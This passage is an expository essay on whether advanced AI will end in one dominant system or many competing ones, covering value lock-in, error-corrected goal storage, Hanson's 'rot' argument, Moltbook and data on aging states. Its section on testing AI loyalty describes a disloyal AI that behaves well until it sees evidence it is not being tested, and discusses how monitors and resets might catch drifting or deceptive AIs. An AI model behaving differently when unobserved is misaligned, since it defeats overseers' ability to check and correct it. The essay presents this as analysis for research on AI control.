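# Competition and diversity among advanced AI systems, and the long-run future

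## One AI or many: the question and its terms

Several companies now build AI systems of roughly similar strength, and newer models regularly overtake the leading ones. Researchers who think about AI's long-run effects disagree about whether this will last and whether it would be good if it did. One system might eventually become so much more capable than the rest that it, or the people who control it, could run the world without opposition. Or many systems might keep competing and trading with one another for as long as civilization lasts.

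The disagreement involves three questions. Will leading AI systems always give way to newer ones, or will one eventually take the lead for good? If a single agent gained control and had no competitors, could it keep learning and improving, or would it stagnate? Would values stay open to change for longer in a world with many different AIs and many ideas in dispute than in a world with one AI? Answering one question doesn't settle the others. For instance, the lead could keep changing hands forever while each new system inherited the values of the last.

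For a long time, most writers on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) assumed that a single system would dominate. *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, an essay on AI policy, traces this assumption from Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological singularity, through Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario of one AI that rapidly improves itself, to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world. The essay then describes a shift toward expecting many systems. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent capability would come from many specialized AI services with bounded tasks. In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a "patchwork" in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of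 human intellectual work) arises from an economy of narrower agents. The essay grants that a single system could still dominate, partly because computing power remains concentrated.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

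The definition concerns the highest level of decision-making and leaves open how many agents exist below it. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler in the ordinary sense. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can check one another's compliance, the holdouts may do better by joining, and the code could become universal. Bostrom counts such a code as a singleton if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior across the whole world.

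A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with goals of their own, much as a liberal democracy does, and those agents could decide what the singleton as a whole aims at. A superintelligent machine in this role might do little more than guarantee security, almost unnoticed. Bostrom warns against assuming that every possible singleton would have the habits of large human bureaucracies (rigidity, lack of imagination, a tendency to micromanage). The warning matters because it is disputed whether those habits come from a lack of rivals or from the limitations of the bureaucracies' staff.

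According to Bostrom, any singleton could solve global coordination problems, for example by stopping an arms race or a scramble for space that burned up resources everyone might have shared. But a bad singleton would lack the outside correction that bad states face today. When one country among many stagnates, competitors may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, foreign technology arrives, and reformers can copy a more successful neighbor. Bostrom notes that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies alive within itself to reduce this risk. He thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, though he calls this an open question.

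Whether something counts as a singleton also depends on what is within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach, and many singletons could exist in a large enough universe if they were too far apart to make contact.

### From one AI to trillions

A multipolar world is one in which several independent powers, AI or human, persist and none can overrule the rest. Scholars of international relations reserve "multipolar" for more than two centers of power and call a world with two "bipolar", but an EA Forum entry (2021) notes that some writers apply the word to anything that is not unipolar. Discussions of AI usually use this looser sense. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, for example, defines such a scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. A unipolar outcome need not involve an AI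 in charge. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes two ways such an outcome could come about. AI companies could work closely with a government or come under its ownership, or an uncontrollable AI could break out.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, whether they cooperate or fight. Several superintelligences that all followed one self-enforcing code would be multipolar in this sense, but they might count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition. Some apparent disagreements about whether "one" or "many" is safer probably reflect only this difference in definitions.

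In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls two possible outcomes "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". Under monotheism, one AI uses each gain in ability to make further gains, outpaces the others and ends up with all the power, so nearly everything depends on its values. Under polytheism, many AIs, perhaps trillions, reach some kind of economic or military equilibrium.

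Millidge divides the polytheistic side further, creating a scale that runs from a single AI, through an oligopoly in which a few distinct AIs compete in a fairly stable balance, to a vast population. That population could be organized as a market society or caught in a Malthusian trap, where numbers grow until they exhaust the available resources and every member has barely enough to survive. Game theory is useful for analyzing alliances among a handful of rivals. Economics and evolutionary theory work better for trillions of AIs because they describe whole populations, and no individual's choice matters much at that scale. The central idea there is selection pressure, meaning that whatever copies itself or gains resources fastest tends to make up a growing share of the population.

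Arguments that hold for one number of AIs may fail for another. The fear that competition will eliminate every value that puts its holder at a disadvantage applies mostly to worlds with many AIs. When there are only a few rivals, coalitions matter more. Millidge distinguishes an agent "more powerful than anybody" from one more powerful than everybody. The first can beat any single rival but still lose to an alliance.

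It also isn't always clear how many AIs there are. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry about the general's own ambitions, but an AI could send an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Whether that makes one agent or two is partly a matter of definition. AIs might also merge, combining their weights (the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) or pooling their aims instead of trading. Millidge accepts that such a merger could create a "super-mind" that amounts to a singleton. He also considers a looser arrangement modeled on slime molds, whose cells gather to reproduce and then disperse.

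Distance makes it harder for a single AI to stay unified. Light takes minutes to cross a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy, and years to reach Alpha Centauri. An AI spread over such distances would have to let its distant parts make their own decisions, and their goals might diverge over time.

### Successors, lock-in and stagnation

A successor is a later AI system that takes over the role of an earlier one, and supersession is the replacement itself. A rival, the same developer or the earlier system itself may build the successor. Influence moves to someone else when a rival's model takes the lead, but control may stay where it was when a developer replaces its own model with a better one. A singleton could in principle continue through many successors, each built by the previous one to serve the same ends.

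Value lock-in is a state in which the values that steer civilization become very unlikely to change for a very long time. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, defines it as a future time when the values that control actions stop changing. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book Hanson was reviewing, has since found the idea harder to define. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that defining it as a state nobody can escape is too narrow, because this excludes rulers who could change their minds but never do, and he regards those as some of the central cases. Asking whether a society stays the same is also inadequate. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, and the rise of the United States or China to global dominance might settle a great deal about the long-run future even if the form of government later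 changed dramatically.

MacAskill therefore prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Global value lock-in happens at a certain time if two things hold:

- Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values.
- After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside the subset.

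The definition is vague about how much smaller the subset must be, and MacAskill accepts that no sharp boundary separates lock-in from weaker kinds of lasting influence.

The definition refers to actors in the plural, and lock-in does not require a singleton. The Forethought essay describes two countries that sign a treaty, build all their military and law-enforcement AIs to uphold it, and can verify each other's systems. The treaty could then bind both indefinitely. If defense became much easier than attack, a balance of power might also last forever, leaving each country free to fix its own values at home. People might even entrench the moral views of their day without a dictator, by designing the minds of the next generation to share them. Conversely, a world republic whose citizens kept arguing and voting could be a singleton with its values still open. Whether one power rules is a separate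 question from whether values can change, though the first may well affect the second.

Stagnation is a lasting halt or steep slowdown in the growth of knowledge, technology or moral understanding. Stagnation and lock-in can each occur without the other, since a civilization with frozen values might keep making discoveries and one with open values might run short of new ideas. They overlap in moral understanding, because a society that cannot revise its values cannot improve them. MacAskill also discusses "technological maturity", the point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could. Technological progress would stop there too, because nothing would be left to find, whereas the worry about a ruler without rivals is that progress would stop well before that point.

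### Where the competition happens

Competition among AIs can occur at four levels. Developers, meaning companies and states, compete for customers, money and influence. Models, the trained systems that developers produce, compete for users. Agents, the running copies of a model, compete for tasks or attention, and one model can run as a million agents at once, each with its own instructions. Ideas and values compete for acceptance, whoever holds them.

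Competition among AI companies does not guarantee that their systems will differ or compete in what they say. Ten companies might compete hard for customers while selling models so similar that everyone receives the same answers. These models would form a monoculture, a set of systems that share the same errors and opinions. Conversely, a single company might run many agents with different training and have them argue with one another.

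Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, is a real example of a system that looks extremely plural when counted by agents but much less so when counted by models. More than 1.5 million agents registered within weeks, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* describes them as overwhelmingly copies of one model, Anthropic's Claude, running through the same software, so the apparent culture could be a single model's tendencies amplified by repetition. *Form Without Function* (2026) supports that reading, finding that the agents hardly ever argued. Changes to the platform's instructions affected how much they posted and how much spam appeared, but their similar identities, flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, and the study attributes these to the underlying models.

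*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found some contrary evidence on Moltbook, where the average content settled down quickly while individual agents remained highly diverse and kept changing the words they used. But varied text is weak evidence of varied aims. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cautions that public records do not show how far users were steering their agents, or whether the agents held stable, differing objectives. Moltbook therefore shows that many agents need not mean many models, but it provides little evidence about how AIs with goals of their own would behave.

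Agents can differ in method or in values. Difference in method, or cognitive diversity, is difference in how agents represent a problem and search for solutions. Two AIs might both want to cure a disease, but one might simulate proteins while the other combs through patient records. Two copies of the same model negotiating for a buyer and a seller would think the same way but have opposed aims. Cognitive diversity plausibly helps a group find solutions and catch mistakes, while diversity of values affects whether anyone keeps questioning the purpose of those solutions.

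A singleton could contain plenty of diversity without any independent powers. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity, if this served its goals, by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep those that score best. The variants would compete, but the singleton would set the rules and decide what counts as winning. So even good evidence that varied teams solve problems better would not, by itself, show that the world needs several independent powers.

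### Four positions and five points of dispute

Those who follow Bostrom hold that a single AI could keep control indefinitely, and that it could keep improving without rivals because it would not have the usual failings of human bureaucracies. Hanson holds that some systems "rot", growing rigid and declining with age, and that if a ruler without competitors rotted, nobody would be left to replace it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" that the danger is competition itself, because it can force each competitor to sacrifice whatever it values beyond winning. Pluralists want many AIs and many contested ideas because they expect these to keep mistakes correctable and values open to revision.

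The positions are not all mutually exclusive. Unchallenged rulers might decay and competition might also erode values, in which case neither one AI nor many would be safe by default. The positions part on five points:

- how long a leading AI can hold its lead before a successor displaces it
- whether an AI would build its own successor, or accept one that somebody else had built
- whether progress needs independent rivals, or internal competition would do
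- whether a group of different AIs finds more than one strong AI working alone
- whether the presence of many AIs actually keeps values open to change

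## The case that a single AI could rule and keep improving

To last and keep improving, a singleton would have to keep control and continue making discoveries. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest argument that it could keep control. The paper assumes AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but doesn't assume superintelligence. It argues that people could use such AI to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument that a singleton could also be inventive comes mainly from Bostrom, who develops it much less.

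### Why past rulers lost control

Finnveden and colleagues begin with four reasons why no government has ever lasted that long, and argue that none of them need apply to a future world government run by AI.

Foreign powers are the most obvious cause. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would have no foreigners to worry about. That advantage comes from being the only power and has little to do with AI, so this part of the argument assumes a singleton and doesn't explain how one would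 arise.

Rulers also age and die, and their successors want different things. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, cites North Korea, where each change of leader brought a new personality and a different level of competence, despite great efforts at continuity. Software doesn't age, and an AI with copies in many places could survive an accident or an assassination. It's unclear how much difference this would make. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators fall for other reasons first.

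The third cause is new technology that favors new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once there was nothing major left to invent. Finnveden and colleagues think these changes might stop mattering sooner, because a small faction, whatever it invented, would find it very hard to overtake a ruler who already had unlimited numbers of loyal AIs.

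Finally, regimes fall to coups and revolutions. A coup usually needs soldiers or police who join in or stand aside. If AIs that shared the ruler's goals did those jobs, nobody would defect, and an uprising without defectors would face a far more powerful opponent.

### Storing a goal without losing it

Removing these causes would achieve little if the ruler's goals became garbled over time. Writing preserves some information about what people valued, but not much. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing the goal in a mind instead, either a computer emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. Whenever it was unclear what "preserving democracy" required, the institution could start a fresh copy of this mind and ask it.

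The stored mind would be a very large file, and files decay. Error correction deals with this by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given period, independently of the others. At the end of each period the institution takes a majority vote and restores every copy to the winning version. The goal is safe unless three or more copies fail in the same period. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability is roughly

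10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

The chance of failure would be 1 in 100 with a single copy and about 1 in 3 million with seven. Storage costs rise in proportion to the number of copies, while the chance of failure falls exponentially.

The regular repairs matter as much as the number of copies. If nobody restored the five copies for 100 periods, each would have a 63% chance of being corrupt by the end, and the majority would be corrupt about three times out of four.

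Real hardware is far more reliable than this. In a reply to a reader, Finnveden started from a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion that any given bit flips on any given day. He calculated that with five copies of each bit and a daily majority vote, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving a billion years without an error. The scheme needs a working civilization to maintain the computers. Calculations can also use majority voting if each step runs on several machines. The extra hardware this takes grows slowly, even for enormous computations.

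All of this depends on the errors being independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, but the institution can deal with that by keeping copies on different continents. Separating the copies doesn't help with a mistake that they all contain. Suppose the founders taught their AI an idea of democracy that gave no vote to digital people, because they hadn't considered that such people might exist. All five copies would agree with one another, and each round of voting would restore the omission. If something has a 1 in 1,000 chance per period of corrupting all five copies at once, the total risk per period is about 1 in 1,000, and adding more copies hardly reduces it.

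### Getting AIs to carry the goal out

The institution would also need AIs that actually pursued the stored goal. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for advanced AI, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution would only need to solve an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, and it wouldn't need to be as efficient as unaligned AI, since a dominant ruler could ban the competition and then spend as long as it liked checking its own systems. The AIs' values would also only need to be close to the founders' values, which might still be an improvement on leaving everything to many generations of descendants. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, rather than human politics carrying on as usual.

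A more difficult objection is that an AI might start out loyal and then change. An AI has to learn in order to be useful. If its values were in a separate file, the institution could protect that file and let everything else change. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and experience shifts them. If AI values are like this, they could drift even if every computer worked perfectly. Error correction ensures that machines store and process data correctly, but it can't prevent changes in values that result from correct processing.

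Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual AIs might drift, and look for ways an institution could stay on course anyway. It could frequently reset its AIs to an earlier, tested state. Some jobs, such as scientific research, require an AI to learn a great deal over a long time and so don't allow frequent resets. In those cases, copies that had learned less could supervise the researcher and approve each new design. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies, tell them the relevant facts in different orders, and let them argue. It would be a warning sign if their conclusions depended on the order.

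It could also test copies in simulated emergencies to see whether they stayed loyal. These tests wouldn't catch everything, because some situations unfold over too long a period to simulate and others are easy to recognize but very hard to fake. For instance, a disloyal AI could behave well until somebody showed it the factors of an enormous number that its testers couldn't factor, and then conclude that it was no longer in a test. To catch such an AI, the testers would have to read its intentions from its internal computations, and Finnveden and colleagues are uncertain how well this will ever work. Information that corrupted an AI might also corrupt the AIs testing it, though Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm.

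Votes and resets work well against random drift, but less well against an argument that changes every copy's mind in the same direction. Copies that hadn't heard the argument could object, but somebody would have to decide whether the others had been corrupted or had learned something. There is no general answer, because what counts as drift depends on what the goal was. An institution that feared drift enough could avoid the question by banning the argument. It could also end all philosophical inquiry, or even stop technological and social change, so that no situation arose that the founders hadn't considered. Finnveden and colleagues think some combination of these measures would more likely than not prevent internal drift. But the most reliable measures would also produce the stagnation that critics of singletons fear.

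### Preventing disruption

Only a global catastrophe or an intelligent opponent could destroy an institution that had copies of everything it needed in many places. Natural disasters on that scale are rare. Finnveden and colleagues say that such disasters threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and that a well-prepared AI civilization could get its energy from other sources. In a few billion years the expanding sun will make life on Earth impossible, so the institution would have to move into space before then.

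The argument assumes that the institution has already become dominant over its opponents, at least for a while. It could then build loyal AIs that vastly outnumbered everyone else, and could monitor the rest of the population. It might not need to interfere much beyond stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from settling parts of space it didn't control. Alien civilizations are the main exception, since they might be stronger than the institution when the two first met. But even in models that assume aliens are fairly common, a meeting is probably billions of years away.

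The institution wouldn't need all this at the start. It could begin with enough security to last a few decades and use that time to work out how to last for centuries.

### How much confidence the argument deserves

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and preventing disruption are solid, and are less sure of those about carrying the goals out. They know of no convincing reason why complete stability would be impossible, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

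Their confidence also depends on the length of time. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel and therefore some new technology, along with luck with aliens and with physical events that nobody can yet predict. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Their more cautious estimate is a probability of at least 20%.

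They don't claim that anyone will build such an institution, or that doing so would be good. Perhaps hardly anybody would want to commit to a goal they couldn't change later. Most people might also come to agree about what is good if they thought about it for long enough, in which case early decisions would matter less. Formation Research agrees with the claims about error correction, but says that nobody has explicitly developed them since. The central technical argument has therefore had little independent scrutiny.

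Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, is unsure about lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly filled that gap a year later. It isn't independent of Karnofsky's treatment, however, because he relied on informal notes by Jess Riedel, and parts of the paper began as an unfinished report by Riedel.

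Karnofsky thinks technology could remove most of the things that have kept societies changing, including death, natural disasters and rulers' limited ability to see what their subjects are doing. He expects competition between societies to be the hardest to remove, since a government with total control at home could still face an attack from abroad. But he suggests that even this competition might end, for example if a developer only a few months ahead in automating science gained the equivalent of several centuries' progress over everyone else. He doesn't claim that this will happen, and he says most of his wider argument would still hold if lock-in were impossible.

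He does give one reason to expect lock-in eventually, which Finnveden and colleagues share. A society that is open to change keeps getting new opportunities to lock itself in, while a locked-in society may never get an opportunity to reopen. If the chance of lock-in stayed at 1% per century, there would be a 63% chance that it had happened within 10,000 years. People might find a way to make lock-in permanently unlikely, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that this would itself be a lasting feature of the world that somebody had stabilized.

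### Problems that rivals may be unable to solve

A stable singleton could still be a terrible one, and Bostrom acknowledges that if it went bad, the whole civilization would go bad with it. He nevertheless sees reasons to want a good one, because it could solve problems that a world of independent powers might never solve. He lists four:

- Arms races, which could end in extinction and are expensive even if no war follows.
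- A wasteful race to colonize space.
- Extreme inequality, if one state or small group gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. The winner might well become a singleton anyway, and Bostrom thinks one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.
- Evolution in a bad direction. Nothing guarantees that the beings who reproduce or copy themselves fastest will be the ones worth having, and a singleton could change the conditions that decide who multiplies.

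Arrangements other than a singleton might also do these things. Finnveden and colleagues also consider agreements enforced by jointly designed AIs, which might end an arms race without merging the rivals into one state. Still, if the enforcers were strong enough to overrule every party on every important question, they would probably be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. The choice may then be how much the shared authority controls. One that only prevented wars would leave much more room for independent experiments than one that also decided who could reproduce.

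Bostrom also concedes that some singletons would waste a lot through extra layers of bureaucracy. Whether the savings from coordination would outweigh that waste depends on how the singleton is governed and what technology it has.

### Could it keep inventing?

Bostrom answers the fear that a singleton would stagnate by arguing that it need not behave like a large bureaucracy. This shows that an inventive singleton is possible, but not that it's likely, and he says that some singletons would be rigid and unimaginative.

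The argument about loyal AIs can strengthen his answer. Human organizations are rigid partly because officials protect their careers, hide bad news from their superiors, and resist changes that would put them out of work. AIs that cared only about the institution's goal would have no such motives, so the loyalty that kept a singleton stable might also make it more flexible. Loyalty wouldn't help, though, if large systems become rigid with age whatever their members want, as Hanson's argument about rot implies.

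A singleton could also generate new ideas without outside rivals. To design a reactor, for instance, it could use an evolutionary algorithm that simulates thousands of designs and combines the best. Bostrom imagines a variety of societies inside a singleton, and it could similarly let regions live under different laws and copy whatever worked. He doesn't try to answer whether competition under a ruler's control produces as much progress as competition between independent powers.

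Improving the AIs themselves would be riskier, because the ruler would have to trust systems more capable than the ones checking them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new AI only slightly more capable than its testers, and having many testers with more combined computing power examine each of its decisions. Once it passed, it could help test the next one. This is probably the most concrete description available of how a singleton might keep improving without losing control, but it is only a sketch. Small errors in judgment might add up over thousands of generations, and adding testers wouldn't reveal a blind spot they all shared.

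Finnveden and colleagues think new technology is unlikely to change an institution's values by itself, and they worry more that philosophy would. A cautious singleton might therefore encourage engineering while restricting moral and philosophical debate. But the two are hard to separate, because once engineers can copy minds, somebody has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. Progress could also conflict directly with control. If the ruler depended on an especially stable kind of AI that wasn't the most capable, it might have to prevent anyone from building a better one.

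A ruling AI could also undo what it had locked in as it became smarter. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on how long lock-in might last, points out that an AI might keep the world in a certain state only as a means to some other goal. If it later found a better means, it might let that state end, much as people might abandon factory farming once technology made it unnecessary. So a singleton with a permanently fixed goal could still repeatedly transform how everyone lived.

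Karnofsky expects progress to slow eventually as fewer improvements remain, so a singleton might only need to stay inventive until it reached technological maturity, however long that took.

The remaining problem is moral understanding, which a fixed goal prevents from improving by design. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that its founders had approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its security would then protect the process by which people revised their values, and the values themselves could still change. This singleton is more appealing than one that enforces a fixed creed, but it would have to give up some of its strongest protections against drift. For example, it couldn't ban an argument just because it changed everyone's mind, since the argument might be right.

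## The case that a ruler without rivals decays

A singleton could keep its goal intact for a million years while getting steadily worse at everything else. Hanson calls this rot, and solving the control problem wouldn't prevent it. Other critics expect a singleton to break up, or to survive only by stopping its members from thinking. These predictions partly conflict, since a singleton that soon broke up couldn't stagnate forever, and they need different replies.

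### Why some systems rot

Hanson makes this argument in *Will World Government Rot?*. Over the last thousand years, nations have grown larger, and many tasks of government have moved from towns to nations and then to global bodies. Policies on medicine, finance, aviation and much else have also converged informally, because policymakers now belong to one international elite and hesitate to depart from its consensus. The world could therefore lose much of the competition between governments without founding a world government.

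Earlier writers had weighed the benefits of global governance, such as suppressing wars, against costs such as the risk of a permanent tyranny. Hanson adds rot, or decline with age, to the costs. He observes that Earth's biosphere keeps accumulating innovations while the organisms in it age and die. Industries with many varied firms keep growing and innovating, while individual firms grow more slowly as they get older. He thinks large software systems, legal codes and empires also decline with age. Industries become less inventive when a few firms dominate them or when regulators tightly control them worldwide, as he thinks has happened with nuclear power.

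Hanson explains the mechanism most fully for software. A program's parts are fairly separate at first, so programmers can change one without touching the others. Over the years they haphazardly add features and adapt the program to new hardware and customers, and the parts come to depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, so programmers make fewer of them.

Hanson doesn't put numbers on this, but simple arithmetic shows how suddenly the problem could become serious. Suppose each change to a program forces an average of 0.5 further changes elsewhere. One intended change then requires 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 changes in total. If the average rises to 0.9, the total becomes 10. If it reaches 1, the expected total is unlimited. A program could seem manageable for years, then become almost impossible to change once its parts are slightly more interdependent.

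Programmers can "refactor" a program, which means simplifying its structure without changing what it does. The emperor Justinian did something similar for Roman law. Refactoring helps for a while, but Hanson says that programmers almost always end up discarding large software systems and writing new ones from scratch.

In Hanson's two examples of lasting renewal, the biosphere and the open industry, individual members still decline, but the whole survives because new organisms and firms replace the old ones. A world government would have no others of its kind to replace it. But Hanson doesn't claim to have shown that it would decay. He ends by asking whether global governance is more like an open industry or an aging organism, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to protect it.

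His examples suggest a pattern but don't test it, and they don't all decline in the same sense. One study he cites found that a firm's chance of dying doesn't depend on its age. So old firms may grow slowly without being more likely to die.

### Could an AI replace itself?

The best reply is that an AI could deliberately test and replace versions of itself, as software companies do with their products. It could build a replacement from scratch, give both versions the same problems, and switch over if the new one did better, keeping the old one in case something went wrong. No state can run a second copy of itself to find out whether a new constitution would work. Engineers could also inspect the AI's code and records far more thoroughly than anyone can inspect a government. AI developers already train new models instead of modifying one model forever.

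This reply works better for the AI than for the civilization around it. Laws, factories, power grids and older programs would have developed together, and nobody could copy a whole economy and rewrite it. Software is also one of Hanson's clearest examples of rot, so an AI wouldn't escape rot just by being software. But it would be easier to replace than the civilization, provided somebody decided to do so.

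Software companies make that decision partly because their customers might leave. A bad singleton would not face that pressure because, as Bostrom concedes, it would lack the rivals, emigration and foreign examples that can rescue a stagnating country. Keeping varied societies inside the singleton would restore some of the pressure, but if the central authority had decayed, no region could overtake and replace it.

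The singleton would therefore have to notice its own decline and choose to replace itself. An AI with no career to protect might replace itself more readily than a human government would. But the decline could still be difficult to notice, because the singleton could compare its performance with its own past and with simulations, but not with that of an independent government.

Bostrom also says that trying to create a singleton by force could do great damage if its opponents still had significant power, and that trying to prevent one could sometimes do harm too.

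### Do states grow fragile with age?

Hanson later added a note to his post about new evidence on ancient states. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Egbert van Nes, Luke Kemp and colleagues applied survival analysis, a method for studying the risk of death, to estimate how likely a premodern state of a given age was to end soon afterward. If age made no difference, a 200-year-old state would face the same risk as a 20-year-old one. In humans, the risk of dying roughly doubles every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so it rises about a thousandfold over about 65 years.

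Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes a study of two datasets, MOROS (324 states) and Seshat (291 political units). In both, the risk of a state ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then stayed about level. The leveling off allowed some states to last for millennia, but even a constant risk adds up over time. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a state would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

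An earlier study, *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011), found that an empire's chance of collapse did not depend on its age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, objects that this study covered only 42 empires, left out everything after AD 600, and missed some empires before then. The larger datasets probably deserve more weight, though the disagreement suggests that the result depends on which states researchers count.

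The data have other weaknesses. Kemp says the dates often stand for processes that took decades, and he left out 30 cases, including the Maya and the Papal States, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. The dataset also counts a new Chinese dynasty or Rome's change from republic to empire as the end of a state, and CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, warns that it doesn't yet separate these from the collapse of a society. Gaps in the historical record could also produce part of the pattern. If historians have forgotten many states that lasted only a few years, young states will look safer than they were.

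Even perfect data on these states would be a poor guide to a ruling AI. Most of the states had rivals, and conquest counts as an ending, so the results can't show how long a ruler would last if nobody could attack it. The results also measure when states ended rather than when they stopped improving. A state could stagnate for centuries without ending, or end because reformers took over.

The results also don't show why the risk rises. Possible causes include environmental damage, inequality, conflict between elites, and growing complexity. An AI government might avoid several of these. Complexity is the closest to Hanson's mechanism and probably the hardest to avoid.

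The researchers think that aging societies recover more slowly from shocks. Resilience describes their example of the Pueblo societies in what is now the southwestern United States, which suffered crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each recovery was slower than the one before. If this holds more generally, a singleton could track its own recovery times as a warning sign and might be able to act on it. The researchers note in the University of Exeter's announcement of the study that some past societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

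Simulations can come closer than history to the case of a ruler without rivals. In the model behind *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of farming states collapsed from internal crises, and growing neighbors absorbed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals strong enough to invade them, yet all of them collapsed from within. This result depends on the assumption that population growth eventually produces more people seeking elite positions than there are positions. The model therefore suggests that safety from invasion doesn't solve an internal problem, but it gives little reason to think an AI government would have this one, because a ruler that staffed its government with copies of itself could make exactly as many as it needed.

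### When government works too well

In later posts, Hanson worries about "cultural drift", a danger that doesn't depend on rot. A society's norms and values change, and too little competition remains to weed out the harmful changes. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that governments used to run only a small part of life because they were bad at running more. This left plenty of room for competition, which shaped how cultures evolved. A more competent government could keep a society functioning with much less competition, and harmful changes could then build up.

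Hanson also hopes that strong government might cure cultural drift. He invented a system called futarchy, in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He expects it to be far more competent than existing governments, and says he can't think of a more promising solution. But he admits that most societies might use it for something else. Those that chose harmful goals would decline faster, while those that chose well could reverse their decline. Hanson thinks this wider spread of outcomes would be good in the long run, although the transition could be painful.

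The long-run benefit presumably requires several societies, so that the successful ones can outlast the others. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers what would happen if there were only one. He says a world government might be just what humanity needs to reach the stars if it had a long-term goal that it couldn't achieve if civilization collapsed. But if its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably toward extinction.

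A ruling AI would raise the same problem, because it might preserve its own goal perfectly while the culture of the people it governed drifted. But it could also detect and correct the drift if its goal gave it a reason to. Hanson's later argument therefore shows how much would depend on the ruler's goal more than it shows that a sole ruler must decay.

Some people will also reject Hanson's standard of decline. He calls a culture adaptive in the biological sense, meaning it survives and spreads well. A cruel culture could do well by that standard. Someone who cares more about how people live might welcome some changes that Hanson counts as harmful drift.

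### Would a single ruler stay single?

"God Hates Singletons", an essay in the magazine Palladium, claims that a lasting singleton is impossible. The essay doesn't lay out its argument as a list, but it has roughly four premises:

1. A lasting singleton must keep its original values and remain a single unified agent.
2. As a value system succeeds, it changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit.
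3. Anything large enough to rule the world needs specialized parts, and these acquire interests of their own.
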